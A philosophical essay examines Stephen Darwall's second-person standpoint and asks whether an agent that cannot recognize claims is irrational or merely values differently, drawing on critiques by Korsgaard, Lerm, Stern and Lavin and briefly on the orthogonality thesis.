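# Is an agent that cannot recognize claims irrational, or only alien in what it values?

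## What would an agent that cannot recognize claims be missing?

Moral philosophers have long asked whether someone who sees no reason to respect other people is reasoning badly or simply cares about different things. A recent version of the question asks this about an agent that cannot recognize claims. A claim is a demand that someone has the standing to make of another person and to hold them to, such as a creditor's demand for repayment. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that moral obligation cannot be understood without claims, and that a claim gets its force from the claimant's authority, not from the good that heeding it would do. If he is right, an agent might know everything about what is good and bad for people and still miss something. We need to know what that is before we can ask whether missing it would be a fault in the agent's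 reasoning.

### Two reasons to move a foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving someone who is standing on your foot a reason to get off. One is to make him aware that you are in pain. If he sympathizes, he will see your pain as a bad state of affairs that there is some reason to end. Anyone able to end the pain has this reason, and it falls to him only because he is so well placed to act. You don't have to address him, because he could notice you whimper or grimace.

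The other way is to tell him to get off. Now you are making a demand, either as the person whose foot it is or on behalf of people in general, who hold one another accountable for treading on feet. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts that you were entitled to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays put, neither of which he had to accept when you only whimpered.

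Philosophers mark part of the difference by calling the reason from pain *agent-neutral*, because one can state it without mentioning the agent who has it ("it would relieve pain"). An *agent-relative* reason refers back to that agent ("it would relieve pain that he himself is causing", "it would keep his promise"). The two kinds of reason usually favor the same act, so it takes a contrived case to show the difference. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall 2006) gives one. You can interfere with A's choices, and if B saw you do it, B would be shocked into not interfering with C's choices in the same way. If interference is just a bad thing to minimize, you have no reason to prefer either option, since one interference will happen whatever you do. But if A has a claim on you, you have a reason not to interfere with A yourself, and you still have it even though C will fare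 worse.

Darwall argues that a claim is more than a source of agent-relative reasons. He imagines a character who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet. This character gives his rule against it more weight than anything else, yet holds that he answers to nobody for keeping it, not even God. His reason is agent-relative, but he respects only the rule and not you. He cannot consistently think that you have a right to his restraint, because he accepts no one's authority to demand anything of him. Requirements of logic are similar. People are rationally required not to contradict what follows from premises they know, but outside some shared inquiry nobody has the standing to demand that anyone else comply.

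The whimper doesn't convey a reason that exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act. Darwall calls this a *second-personal reason*, after the grammatical person of "you", and he calls the perspective people take when they make and acknowledge claims on one another the *second-person standpoint*. An *outcome-based reason*, by contrast, comes from how good or bad a state of the world would be.

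### A circle of four notions

Darwall defines second-personal reasons, authority, claims and accountability together, and holds that each implies the other three, so one can start from any of them. Starting from authority, for example, suppose you have the authority to demand that the man get off your foot. A demand within that authority is a valid claim. It gives him a second-personal reason to comply, which he would not have had without your authority. It also makes him accountable, because he has to answer to you if he does not move. Accountability in turn implies authority, because he can owe an answer only to somebody with the authority to ask for one.

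Saying "you must" is not enough to make a claim. A highwayman demands a traveler's money, but he hardly makes claim to it as rightfully his, as Feinberg (1970) remarks in *The Nature and Value of Rights*. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, a commentary on Darwall's book, Korsgaard describes a demand as an attempt to issue a second-personal reason. The speaker supposes that she has the authority to bind the other person, and whether the attempt succeeds depends on whether conditions of that kind really hold. A claim can also exist without being voiced. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) explain in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint* that, on Darwall's view, stepping on someone's foot is wrong even if the victim never protests, because the victim could justifiably hold the other person to account.

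Darwall concludes from the circle that premises containing none of the four notions never entail a conclusion that contains one. In particular, facts about how it would be desirable for the world to go never entail that you may demand something of somebody. So an agent without the notion of authority could not derive it from even an excellent knowledge of human welfare, and it would lack the other three notions as well.

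This thesis about concepts leaves open whether anyone has the authority in question. The old code of dueling also made demands and held people answerable to them. Yet, as a reviewer of Darwall's *The Second Person Standpoint* observes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person who hears that some act is ungentlemanly and thinks "so what?" makes no error. Darwall has to show that moral claims can't be dismissed in the same way without error.

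### The parents and the broccoli

The man on your foot may just be careless, but Darwall's other main example concerns people who care a great deal. A middle-aged woman returns to her parents' home, and they urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. When she was very small, they could properly decide such things by her welfare alone, and her protests mattered only as evidence of how unpleasant the meal would be and how insisting might affect her later. Suppose they still reason this way.

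The parents can understand that green vegetables are good for her, that she dislikes this one, and that nagging will spoil the evening and perhaps the visit. They can also understand that running one's own life is part of what makes an adult's life go well, so pushing her does its own harm. Parents with a wider notion of the good might add that free choice is valuable apart from anyone's welfare. After weighing all this, they may decide to leave her alone, or they may decide that her diet matters more. Darwall thinks the second decision would almost certainly be wrong, but he would object even if they had judged her welfare correctly, because their reasoning contains "one or two thoughts too many".

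The parents have missed that, within limits, the decision is hers. Her refusal ought to settle the matter, but they have treated it as one consideration to weigh against others. They have also missed that they are answerable to her if they go ahead anyway, and they will misunderstand how to put things right afterwards. If they think they only misjudged her interests, they will see reason to regret the error and do better next time, but not that they owe her an apology for overriding her claim. An apology would acknowledge her particular standing to complain. Other people can blame the parents for what they did, but only she, or someone acting for her, can press the complaint as her own.

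The daughter could give her parents either kind of reason. She could argue that she will be better off choosing her own food, or she could tell them to back off. They may let her leave the broccoli in either case, so one evening's conduct reveals little about which reason they acted on. But new findings about the benefits of greens would reopen the argument about her welfare, while they would not affect her demand that her parents back off.

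A defender of outcome-based reasoning could reply that sensible parents know they are poor judges of a grown daughter's interests, so they would adopt a firm policy of never overruling her and would not reconsider it with every new finding. These parents would behave mostly like parents who recognize their daughter's claim to decide for herself, but they would still not understand that she has such a claim. They follow the policy because things go best when they do. If they overruled her, they would think they had broken their own good rule, but not that they had wronged her or had to answer to her for it.

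### The claim-blind agent

An agent that has the parents' limitation in everything it does could be called *claim-blind*. It acts for reasons but sees no claims as reasons. It lacks what Darwall calls *second-personal competence*, the capacity to recognize a claim as a reason and to act on it for that reason.

Such an agent can learn that people shout when it treads on their feet, that they remember, and that some hit back while others call the police. It may predict all this better than most people can, and plan around it. But it takes "get off my foot" only as evidence of pain and a sign of trouble to come. Darwall compares this to boxing, where a fighter respects his opponent's left jab without supposing that the jab has any authority over him. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he makes the same distinction with the word "expect". By agreeing to the interview, he gave Marshall the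 standing to send questions in the expectation that he would answer, which he says is more than a prediction. An agent that cannot recognize claims could predict that Darwall would answer, but it would not recognize Marshall's standing to expect it.

If a protest is treated as evidence, it can be overridden by better evidence. Even testimony, which one person addresses to another, carries no more weight than the reliability of the witness allows. If a claim-blind agent standing on your foot learns that you feel nothing through your steel toecap and that you are much too timid to make trouble, your "get off" no longer carries any weight with it. A demand that rests on your authority over your own foot would still hold after both discoveries.

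Punishment also looks different to an agent that cannot recognize claims. In one of Darwall's examples, a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups and, when he seems reluctant, reminds him that disobedience will mean detention. She takes herself to be entitled to impose this penalty, and she has to suppose that warning him of it differs from threatening him with the same confinement when she has no right to impose it. A claim-blind private would find no use for this difference in deciding what to do. He would decide whether to do the push-ups according to how bad detention would be and how likely he was to be detained.

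None of this makes the claim-blind agent selfish or cruel. Feinberg imagined a society of roughly this kind, which he named Nowheresville. Its people have as much benevolence and sympathy as possible, obey the law, and have exacting consciences, but they have no rights. Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it, but when two of them collide, neither has a grievance against the other, whoever was at fault. A servant who gets no reward for splendid work is not aggrieved. People who are treated badly may resort to force or trickery, but it does not occur to them to demand their due. Feinberg thought the place badly impoverished because claiming lets people look one another in the eye as equals. This is a moral complaint, and nothing in the description suggests that the inhabitants reason poorly.

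The inability to recognize claims is easy to confuse with two more familiar failings. Darwall does not classify agents this way, but the examples are his. A *disobedient* agent acknowledges a claim and breaks it. A private who thinks the sergeant is entitled to give her order, but slips off to sleep anyway, is disobedient. If he later feels guilty or makes excuses, he is acknowledging her authority again. An *unmoved* agent understands the claim and knows what it would be to owe somebody compliance, but sees no reason in it to act, or none that moves him. Hobbes's "fool" and Hume's "sensible knave", sceptics who ask why they should be just when injustice pays, are unmoved. Darwall allows that both can accept his analysis of what morality purports to demand while denying that the demands give anyone a genuine reason.

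From outside, the knave and the claim-blind agent may be hard to tell apart, because both will disregard a claim when it suits them. But only the knave can take up the second-person standpoint, and he may well do so as soon as somebody cheats him. He has argued himself into his doubt, and others might argue him out of it. The claim-blind agent has no such doubt, because it never considers a claim as a possible reason. It could learn when people use the word "owe" and use it correctly itself, as an anthropologist can master the rules of a taboo that she doesn't feel bound by.

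### Two verdicts

Whether claim-blindness is a defect of reason depends partly on what one thinks agency involves. *Constitutivism* is the view that some norms bind every agent because they are part of what agency is. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) uses the example of chess. Someone who moves the pieces without aiming at checkmate is not really playing, so checkmate sets a standard for every player. On his summary, Korsgaard holds that action also has a built-in standard, Kant's Categorical Imperative, which requires acting only on maxims that one could will as universal law. If that principle requires respect for other people, an agent that gives their claims no weight falls short as an agent.

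In the debate about artificial intelligence, the *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Since that list doesn't include recognizing claims, the thesis seems to allow for a highly capable claim-blind agent. But Bostrom deliberately speaks of intelligence rather than rationality, which some philosophers take to require more.

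Darwall holds that the claim-blind agent is missing reasons, but he argues for this differently than Korsgaard does. He thinks an agent could act on outcome-based reasons alone (his book calls it the naive practical reasoner) and that acting for reasons would not by itself commit it to anything further. He also argues that whoever makes or heeds a claim is committed to the equal dignity of all free and rational persons, but that argument does not apply to an agent that does neither. His case against such an agent is that people who have taken up the second-person standpoint have the more comprehensive view. They see the claims as well as the outcomes that the agent sees, so they can tell that it would "fail to appreciate" reasons that they can validate. The broccoli case gives this some appeal. Anyone who sees the daughter's point can also follow her parents' reasoning about diet, but the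 parents cannot follow hers, so it is natural to think that they are missing something.

The rival view is that the agent is merely different. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic asks why we should not call it another form of rational agent, "neither better nor worse", just as plants are a different form of life from animals; a red oak is not deficient for being unable to move about or feel. The agent could be consistent in its beliefs and plans, well informed, and better than any human at achieving its aims. People who take this side need not count it against the agent that others perceive demands it misses. The duelist also perceives demands that everyone else misses, and nobody thinks everyone else reasons worse because of it.

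On Darwall's account of competence, making someone answerable for meeting a demand means supposing that he can appreciate its authority for himself, at least once somebody points it out. If claims apply only to those who can accept them, the claim-blind agent may not have the reasons it fails to see. The natural reply is that people often overlook reasons they have. It may be in a patient's interest to take his medicine, for example, even if nothing could ever get him to see it. But Darwall uses that same example to show how prudence differs from claims.

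## Does making or heeding a claim commit an agent to everyone's equal standing?

Darwall thinks claims differ from prudence because nobody can hold a person to a demand without assuming that the person could hold himself to it. From this he argues that anyone who makes or heeds any claim, even a military order, is committed to the *equal dignity* of all free and rational persons, meaning their shared authority to make claims on one another. On this view, a tyrant who gave orders while denying his subjects that authority would contradict himself. It is less clear whether the argument applies to an agent that neither makes nor heeds claims.

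### From a demand to equal dignity

Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, retells the case of the trodden foot with names for the two people: Arnold is standing on the foot, and Bella wants him off it. In numbered steps, Darwall's argument goes roughly like this:

1. When Bella demands that Arnold move, she presupposes that she has the authority to demand it and that her authority gives him a reason to comply.
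2. She also presupposes that he is accountable to her if he does not.
3. To hold Arnold accountable is not to push him into complying. Bella has to suppose that he can freely accept her demand as a reason and hold himself to it.
4. He can do so only if he can make the same demand of himself, from a standpoint that he and Bella share.
5. From that standpoint, the authority behind a demand cannot depend on who happens to be speaking. It has to be an authority that both of them have as free and rational persons.
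6. So Bella, in making the demand, is committed to an authority that all free and rational persons share. Arnold is committed to it too if he accepts the demand.

Darwall uses the term *normative felicity conditions* for the conditions a demand must meet to give someone a second-personal reason. A sergeant who barks an order at a private in the enemy's army may scare him into obeying, but her order does not meet these conditions because she has no authority over him. Dall'Agnol (2006) asked Darwall in an interview, *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, what would follow if the person he took to be free were in fact under hypnosis. Darwall answered that we are always "making a bet on the freedom of anyone we hold responsible", and that we might be wrong. The six steps therefore concern what people must suppose when they make demands, and it takes a further argument to show that what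 they suppose is true.

Step 3 comes from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century theorist of natural law who held that moral obligations are God's commands. God could frighten people into obedience, but fear of hell would give them only a prudential reason to obey. Stern (2014) explains in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands* that Pufendorf thought God could obligate only beings able to accept his authority and to blame themselves for defying it. Darwall calls the alternative "goading". Bella would be goading Arnold if she offered him money to move or warned him that she was about to kick, because she would be appealing to what he already wants or fears and not to her authority.

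Pufendorf did not conclude from this that people have any authority of their own to match God's, and Darwall doubts that he would have accepted that on reflection. To argue for equality, Darwall turns to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who wrote in the 1790s about one person "summoning" another to act. Fichte also made the summons a condition of self-consciousness, but Darwall's argument here needs only the idea that a summons presupposes that both parties are competent to act on claims and have authority and responsibility as free and rational beings.

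The argument allows for rank. On Korsgaard's account of it, an officer who gives an order addresses the soldier as a person who happens to be under her command. She expects him to see, as she does, that being under her command gives anyone in his place a reason to obey. They can both see this only from a point of view they share, and from that point of view they are equals. She may still order him about, but only in ways he could accept without giving up his dignity. A slave owner's orders would likewise depend on a standing that he denies to the people he owns. Darwall does not go so far as to call slavery a conceptual confusion, but Korsgaard thinks he should accept that it involves some sort of contradiction.

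### Authority over whom?

In a 2007 comment on the book in *Ethics*, the philosopher Gary Watson objected that Darwall's premises do not entail his conclusion. Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, finds the objection convincing and develops much the same criticism at length. Even if Bella has authority over Arnold, and Arnold must have authority over himself to hold himself to her demand, the authority they share is only over Arnold. This does not yet give him any authority over Bella. Lerm compares a joke of her partner's. When he says that he loves her and she answers "me too", he asks whether she means that she loves herself, as if she were sharing his love for her rather than returning it.

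Darwall could reply that Arnold and Bella have their authority simply as free and rational persons, so everybody would have it. He thinks this is the most natural way to interpret a demand like Bella's, but Lerm doubts it. A lecturer has authority over her own students and a government over its own citizens, and Bella's standing seems to come from the foot being hers. Even if the wider reading were more natural, Bella's demand would make just as much sense on the narrower one, so it gives us no reason to choose between them.

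A second possible reply appeals to consistency. Two people have authority over Arnold, but so far only Bella has authority over Bella. If they are alike in being free and rational, this looks arbitrary. Lerm takes the reply seriously but thinks it would give Darwall the wrong kind of equality. Arnold would have to respect Bella's authority because he has reason to be consistent, which is something he owes to himself, not to her. A simpler difficulty is that consistency requires us to treat people alike only when they are alike in the relevant respect, and someone who believes in rank denies that being free and rational is what's relevant.

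Stern finds a gap earlier in the argument, because someone can hold himself to a demand without having the authority to make demands. If a soldier skips his push-ups, the whole platoon can blame him and he can blame himself, but only the sergeant can make push-ups compulsory. Her order gives him a new reason, while blame responds to a reason he already had. Darwall accepts this point about blame elsewhere in his book. Pufendorf's God could therefore need subjects who can blame themselves and still be the only one whose commands create obligations.

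One might answer that people who blame each other are already making demands, since they expect an explanation or an apology. Stern replies that believers in divine command can accept this. On their view, people demand that others comply with God's law, and wrongdoers owe God the apology. People would still have a standing that desks and trees lack, but not an authority equal to God's.

### The commander and the soldier

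Korsgaard describes a case in which two people seem to meet all the felicity conditions without supposing that they are equals. A commander and a soldier both believe that rank alone entitles superiors to command and gives inferiors reason to obey. When the commander gives an order, he assumes that he has the authority to give it, and the soldier agrees. The soldier obeys because he accepts the principle, not out of fear, and he thinks himself answerable if he shirks. They even share a standpoint, because both see the order through the same belief about rank. But neither needs to think that the soldier has any authority simply as a person.

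Darwall could object that the goodness of a state of affairs does not in general entitle anyone to demand it. Korsgaard anticipates this objection. The commander and soldier do not derive the commander's authority from some other good in obedience, because their beliefs about rank already include his right to command and the soldier's duty to answer to him. Most demands outside morality rest on an established relation of this sort. If people can treat each such relation as basic, only demands that are already moral will presuppose equality, and the argument cannot lead anyone into morality from outside.

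Korsgaard herself accepts that everyone has equal standing. She thinks Kant can establish it, because anyone who takes a principle to bind unconditionally must also judge it fit to be a universal law. She argues that Darwall lost the use of this argument when he allowed that an agent could freely adopt some other principle and act on it.

Darwall answered his critics in the same journal with *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* (2007). One line, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *The Moral Standpoint* (2010), suggests how he would deal with the soldier. He says that moral reasoning must follow a formal principle like the Categorical Imperative if it is to lead to conclusions that we can be responsible for reaching. He gives the reasoning behind this in his 2006 article on autonomy. When we hold people responsible for meeting an obligation, we assume that they could have worked it out for themselves.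 If they are under the obligation just because they are free and rational, then being free and rational must be enough to work it out.

Suppose that the soldier loses his faith in rank. The commander will probably still blame him when he disobeys, and so must think that the soldier could still have seen the order as binding. But they no longer share a belief about rank. On Darwall's view, they can now both reason only from what free and rational persons can demand of one another.

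This poses some difficulty for the commander, but he can insist that the authority of rank is a plain truth, open to anyone who thinks clearly, and that the soldier has made a mistake. He would then be treating the soldier as fully competent to grasp the demand, but not as an equal in authority. Besides, Darwall's reasoning concerns obligations that people have just because they are free and rational, whereas the soldier has to obey because he is a soldier. Pauer-Studer raises a related doubt when she argues that we may have to credit people with certain abilities before we can blame them, but it does not follow that their reasoning about what to do must itself be second-personal.

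Darwall might instead deny that the commander is making claims. *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics* (Stern 2014) reviews later essays in which Darwall contrasts respect for persons with the respect that honor cultures give to rank. People who care about honor defer to those above them and feel contempt for anyone who falls short, but they need not express that contempt to the person they despise. Blame calls on its target to respond, so a commander who merely despised his failing soldiers might not be holding them accountable. But Darwall can hardly say this of every hierarchy, because his own stock example of someone who makes claims is a sergeant giving orders.

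The argument does seem to establish the more modest point that whoever holds a person to a demand must credit him with second-personal competence, and so cannot consistently regard him as a mere tool or obstacle. But the competence to heed claims is different from the authority to make them. Darwall connects the two by holding that we have our common authority "simply by virtue of being capable of entering into relations of mutual accountability", as he told Dall'Agnol. The commander rejects that premise, and giving orders does not commit him to it.

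### An agent that makes no claims and heeds none

If somebody repairs the step to equality, the argument will apply to everyone who makes or heeds claims. Even Hume's sensible knave, if he protested at being cheated, would commit himself to an authority that he otherwise disregards. A claim-blind agent never protests in this sense. It assumes no authority of its own and accepts nobody else's, so it can disregard the equal dignity of persons without contradicting anything it thinks or does. Darwall argues separately that such an agent overlooks reasons it has, but overlooking them would not make it inconsistent.

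Addressing an agent cannot by itself commit it to anything. Darwall writes that the address of a second-personal reason commits "addresser and addressee alike", and Lerm at first takes this to answer the amoralist, who asks why he should be moral. On this reading, if you tell an amoralist to get off your foot, simply addressing him commits him to your equal dignity. But then you could commit him by speaking a language he does not understand. Any commitment on his part must come from how he responds, so it matters how much a hearer has to do to count as heeding a claim, and Darwall thinks it is very little.

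According to Darwall, I acknowledge your authority to put a claim before me "in even considering your claim", and I am then already acting on a second-personal reason. Somewhat similarly, a judge who hears a petition and dismisses it has still treated the petitioner as entitled to a hearing. If considering a demand always involved this acknowledgment, a claim-blind agent could avoid the commitment only by ignoring demands, and it would then predict people very poorly.

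But a spy who intercepts the petition can study it as closely as the judge does without granting the petitioner anything. He wants to know what she is after, how angry she is and what she will do if the court turns her down. A claim-blind agent can weigh demands in the same way, purely as data about the speaker, and it discounts them as freely as other people discount advice. On Darwall's own account, advice makes a claim on the hearer's beliefs about what he has reason to do, and he may discount it if the adviser is unreliable. A demand makes a claim on his conduct, and he may not discount it merely because the speaker is a poor judge of what is best.

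The agent may even have to work out whether a demand is valid by local standards. If a farmer orders it off a field, the police are more likely to come if the farmer owns the field than if he is trespassing too. The agent can take account of who owns the land, and of who believes that owners may give such orders, without sharing that belief.

Darwall's remark looks too strong even for people who recognize claims. A woman who gets a letter from a stranger claiming to own her house will check the deeds, because she could lose her home if he is right. She really wants to know whether his claim is valid, but she need not think he was entitled to a hearing. She differs from the spy because she would accept a valid claim as a reason to give up the house. If "considering" a claim means asking whether to accept it as such a reason, then people who consider claims have indeed taken up the second-person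 standpoint, but a claim-blind agent never considers one.

Korsgaard is tempted to extend the argument to ordinary talk. She suggests that talking to someone with the expectation that he will understand is itself a kind of command, to think certain thoughts if not to believe them. An agent that spoke to people at all would then be making claims on them. But a claim-blind agent could choose its words for their likely effects, expecting people to understand only in the way that it expects a kettle to boil. Darwall would not count ordinary talk as enough in any case, since he thinks that only claims on people's conduct rest ultimately on authority.

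### Threats, bargains and borrowed words

An agent can pressure people without ever making a demand in Darwall's sense. Someone who says "Move, or I'll break your toe" need only assume that the hearer understands the threat, believes it and wants to keep his toe intact, even though the words may sound like a demand. If the hearer refuses, the speaker may have reason to carry out the threat so that people believe the next one, but the refusal gives the speaker no grounds for complaint. Offering the hearer ten pounds to move works the same way.

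Bargains that take time are harder to fit into this pattern. Suppose the agent pays now for goods that a seller will deliver next week. Most people would say that the seller has promised, and that the buyer may therefore demand the goods. Darwall thinks that promises work because people already have authority over themselves and one another. A claim-blind buyer would conclude only that the seller will probably deliver, because he wants more business or would otherwise forfeit a deposit. When the agent is the one who has to deliver, it may choose to default and accept the penalty. It can trade on these terms wherever the incentives are strong enough, but it would treat a person's word only as evidence of what that person will do.

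An agent that trades with people will notice that "you promised" and "you owe me" often work better than threats, and it may start to say such things itself. It would then be uttering demands without believing it had the authority to make them. Liars similarly pretend to believe what they say. Their listeners have a grievance, but a liar's own beliefs may be consistent, and so may the agent's.

Korsgaard finds something "especially perverse" in both lying and giving orders to slaves, because each uses a person's own subjectivity as a mere means. This describes a wrong to the listener. To show that the agent also contradicts itself, she needs her wider theory, on which all reasons come from the authority that minds have over themselves and one another.

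People can also make demands without speaking. The philosopher P. F. Strawson held that being prone to resentment and indignation is already a way of making a demand, and Darwall follows him. Suppose a blackmailer relies openly on his threat and never pretends that his victim owes him anything. If she pays him in forged notes and he feels wronged, he is holding her to something. He has taken up the second-person standpoint, so Darwall's argument applies to him as much as to any sergeant. A claim-blind blackmailer would check the notes more carefully next time, but he would not feel wronged.

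## Does an agent that never makes or heeds claims overlook reasons it has?

Darwall's argument for equal dignity applies only to those who make or heed claims, so it does not apply to an agent that does neither. He still thinks such an agent is mistaken, because there are reasons it does not see. But earlier in the same book he uses such an agent to refute other followers of Kant, treating it as a perfectly intelligible reasoner. It is not obvious that these two views of the agent are consistent.

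### An agent that sees only better and worse

Darwall's imagined agent, the *naive practical reasoner*, acts only on outcome-based reasons. Suppose it wants a neglected orchard to bear fruit again. As Korsgaard explains, it treats its desires as something like perceptions of what is valuable. Just as someone who sees drops on the window believes that it is raining, the naive reasoner, wanting the orchard restored, believes that a restored orchard would be good. That good, rather than its own desire, is its reason to prune the trees, and anyone else who could prune them has the same reason.

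The agent deliberates in the way that Darwall finds described in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*. It ranks the states of the world it could bring about, allows for the difficulty and drawbacks of each, and chooses the act that leads to the best one. It ranks them by its preferences, which it can correct. If it learns that the overgrown trees shelter a rare moth, it may come to prefer leaving them alone, and it will think it was wrong before about what was best.

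Deciding what to do is then much like deciding what to believe, except that the naive reasoner tries to work out how it would be good for the world to be, rather than how it is. Nobody can come to believe that the orchard will recover on the ground that believing it would be nice, because belief has to rest on evidence. Darwall argues that if action really aimed at the best outcome, it would be just as impossible to decide on an act for a reason unrelated to outcomes.

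The naive reasoner is one kind of claim-blind agent, but there could be others. The character who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet, but does not answer to anyone for it, does not see claims as reasons either. He is not a naive reasoner, because he follows his rule whether or not doing so leads to a better outcome.

### Why Darwall needs it to be possible

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant tried to derive the moral law from the idea of a free agent. He reasoned that outside causes do not direct a free will, but that a will must operate by some law. A free will must therefore give itself its law, and Kant thought only the Categorical Imperative fit this description. If he was right, the moral law binds anyone who acts for reasons.

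Darwall uses the naive reasoner to block this argument. No outside cause interferes with its reasoning. It acts on the principle that one should bring about the best outcome one can, which it has made its own and thinks valid for every rational agent. It seems to have all the freedom that acting for reasons requires, yet its principle is not the Categorical Imperative. Pauer-Studer quotes Darwall's conclusion that nothing "in the bare project of acting for reasons, first-personally" commits an agent to autonomy in Kant's sense. That kind of autonomy requires reasons that do not depend on the value of any outcome. Darwall thinks we have to make demands on one another, and answer them, to discover that we can act on such reasons.

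Douglas Lavin, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks this overreaches. Many Kantians will deny that the description fits any possible rational agent. To refute them, Darwall would have to prove that such an agent is possible or produce a real one, and he does neither. Lavin concludes that Darwall uses the example to express doubt about the Kantian project but does not refute it. But doubt may be nearly all Darwall needs, because the Kantians are the ones offering a derivation, and they still have to justify the step that the naive reasoner example brings out. Korsgaard accepts the burden of showing that her account of agency is better, and she tries to meet it by arguing that every agent already answers to itself.

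### The claim on page 277

Since Darwall allows that an agent could act for reasons without making or heeding claims, he has to say what would be wrong with doing so. He admits that his arguments about equal dignity are all consistent with the second-person standpoint being "no more than rationally optional". He also points out that people find it hard to avoid that standpoint. Even Stalin resented others and, as Pauer-Studer recounts, looked for failings in his adversaries so that his cruelty towards them would seem intelligible. But Darwall concedes that this difficulty does not make avoiding the standpoint incoherent, and does not quite settle whether we should adopt it.

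On page 277 of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall writes that someone who somehow avoided the second-person standpoint would fail to appreciate what the rest of us can validate as reasons from "a more comprehensive view that includes it". He supports this with an account, which Korsgaard sets out, of what belief and action aim at. Both have a *formal* aim, which is to believe or do whatever there is reason to believe or do. Belief also has a *substantive* aim, which is truth. The naive reasoner supposes that action has a substantive aim too, that of bringing about valuable states of the world, and Darwall calls this an illusion. When you tell me to get off your foot, you have to suppose that I can comply simply because I accept your authority, and if I can, action does not have that substantive aim.

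On this account, the agent mistakenly thinks that the value of an outcome is the only reason anyone could act on. A well-informed agent could correct that mistake fairly easily. It might observe that people repay unenforceable debts because they think they owe the money. It would then accept that claims motivate people but still deny that a creditor's authority is a good reason to pay, just as a historian can learn that generals acted on omens without concluding that omens are reasons.

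### The oak and the birdwatcher

Lavin asks what mistake an agent would commit by opting out of making and heeding claims, like Rousseau's solitary walker. He compares the agent to a red oak, which is not deficient for being unable to feel, to suggest that practical reason might come in several forms, as life does, with none better than another. Darwall seems to assume that it does not. Lavin thinks this assumption fits badly with Darwall's own use of the naive reasoner to argue, against Kant, that acting for reasons need not involve the second-person standpoint.

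Darwall can answer that the naive reasoner, unlike an oak, is trying to do what there is reason to do, because that is the formal aim of action. An oak doesn't fail when it feels nothing, because it isn't trying to perceive anything. The reasoner is more like a birdwatcher who wants to list every bird in a wood but cannot hear very high notes. She will miss the goldcrests and fall short of her own aim, even if she is pleased with her list.

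But the birdwatcher tries to spot every bird in the wood, while an agent tries to act only on the reasons that apply to it. If you have promised to practise the cello, you have a reason to practise, but I don't overlook anything by not practising. So the birdwatcher is a good comparison only if other people's claims give reasons to an agent that never makes or heeds claims.

### Reasons it has, or reasons it would have had

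Korsgaard asks whether someone who never makes or answers demands is blind to reasons she already has, or only to reasons that taking part would have given her. A woman who never joined a choir has no reason to attend its rehearsals, so she overlooks nothing by staying at home. But a man who never opens his post may still owe tax. Darwall needs claims to be like the tax, giving reasons even to someone who never makes or answers demands.

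Darwall evidently thinks that such an agent does overlook reasons it has. Korsgaard quotes his remark that "not even universal disrespect can destroy the dignity of free and rational persons". Nobody confers dignity, so nobody can take it away by ignoring it. If a whole city stopped recognizing a beggar's claims, he would still have them, and the citizens would have reasons they no longer saw. This is the most persuasive part of Darwall's case, because it would be strange if people could free themselves of their reasons to respect the beggar by refusing to deal with him.

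Some of Darwall's other remarks seem to suggest the opposite. He says that a second-personal reason would not exist if it could not be addressed to someone. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that he faces a dilemma, because he holds both that address gives people reasons they would otherwise lack and that all moral obligation is second-personal in just this way. Read strictly, this would mean that I had no obligation to keep off your foot until you protested. But Darwall also holds that a claim can exist without being voiced, as long as somebody could press it.

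This deals with the solitary walker, who could take up the standpoint and chooses not to, but not with an agent that lacks the capacity altogether. Darwall's own theory counts against him here, because it implies that such an agent has no second-personal reasons to overlook. Darwall thinks we can make demands only of those with second-personal competence, whereas ordinary reasons can exist even for people who are in no position to know of them. He also says that our capacity to make and acknowledge claims is what makes us accountable and "hence subject to the moral law", so an agent without that capacity would not be subject to it. The beggar would keep his authority over every competent person in the city, but he would have none over this agent.

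An agent that never makes or heeds claims could still be wrong about other people's reasons. Suppose the parents of the middle-aged daughter ask such an agent whether to keep urging her to eat her broccoli. It will tell them to weigh her diet against the spoiled evening, and to persist if her diet matters more. The parents can heed their daughter's refusal. If Darwall is right, her refusal gives them a reason to stop, and the agent has advised them badly. An oak doesn't make this mistake, because it has no opinion about what anyone has reason to do. So the agent may well fail to appreciate something, but its failure would be a false belief about other people's reasons, not a failure to respond to its own. Darwall seems to claim more than this on page 277.

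Korsgaard also doubts whether Darwall can still call the agent possible. In a footnote, Darwall considers two conclusions that one might draw after giving up the naive view: that action has no substantive aim, or that its substantive aim is autonomy. If all action aimed at autonomy, nobody could act merely to bring about good outcomes, so the naive reasoner would be impossible and Darwall could not use it against Kant. Korsgaard does not want to rest much on a footnote, and Darwall can avoid the problem by saying that action has only its formal aim. An agent that looks for reasons only in outcomes would then still be acting, though it might be mistaken about how many kinds of reason there are. But Darwall could not then appeal to the aim of action to show that there are other kinds.

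### What the wider view explains

Darwall could also defend the word "comprehensive" by pointing to things that the narrower view cannot explain. One of his examples comes from economics and utilitarian ethics, where twentieth-century theorists increasingly measured how well people's lives went by whether they got what they preferred, rather than by pleasure. Darwall thinks that getting what one prefers is a poor measure of benefit. Many environmentalists work for results that may not come until long after they are dead, and it is hard to believe that they could benefit from those results as much as they care about them, if they benefit at all.

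Yet the idea that public decisions should respond to people's preferences remains attractive. Darwall conjectures that its appeal comes from the idea that people are entitled to a kind of vote in matters that concern them. If so, the theorists were responding to a claim that they mistook for a benefit.

He makes a similar point about individual projects. Suppose a neighbor is spending his retirement on a matchstick model of a cathedral, and we think he could do something much better. Most of us would still think we had some reason not to interfere, even if we could steer him painlessly into a more rewarding hobby. The naive reasoner can consider how much he enjoys the work, how annoyed he would be if he found us out, and any other good in his choosing freely. Beyond these, it has no reason to leave him to it. Darwall can give a further reason, which is that the choice is the neighbor's to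 make.

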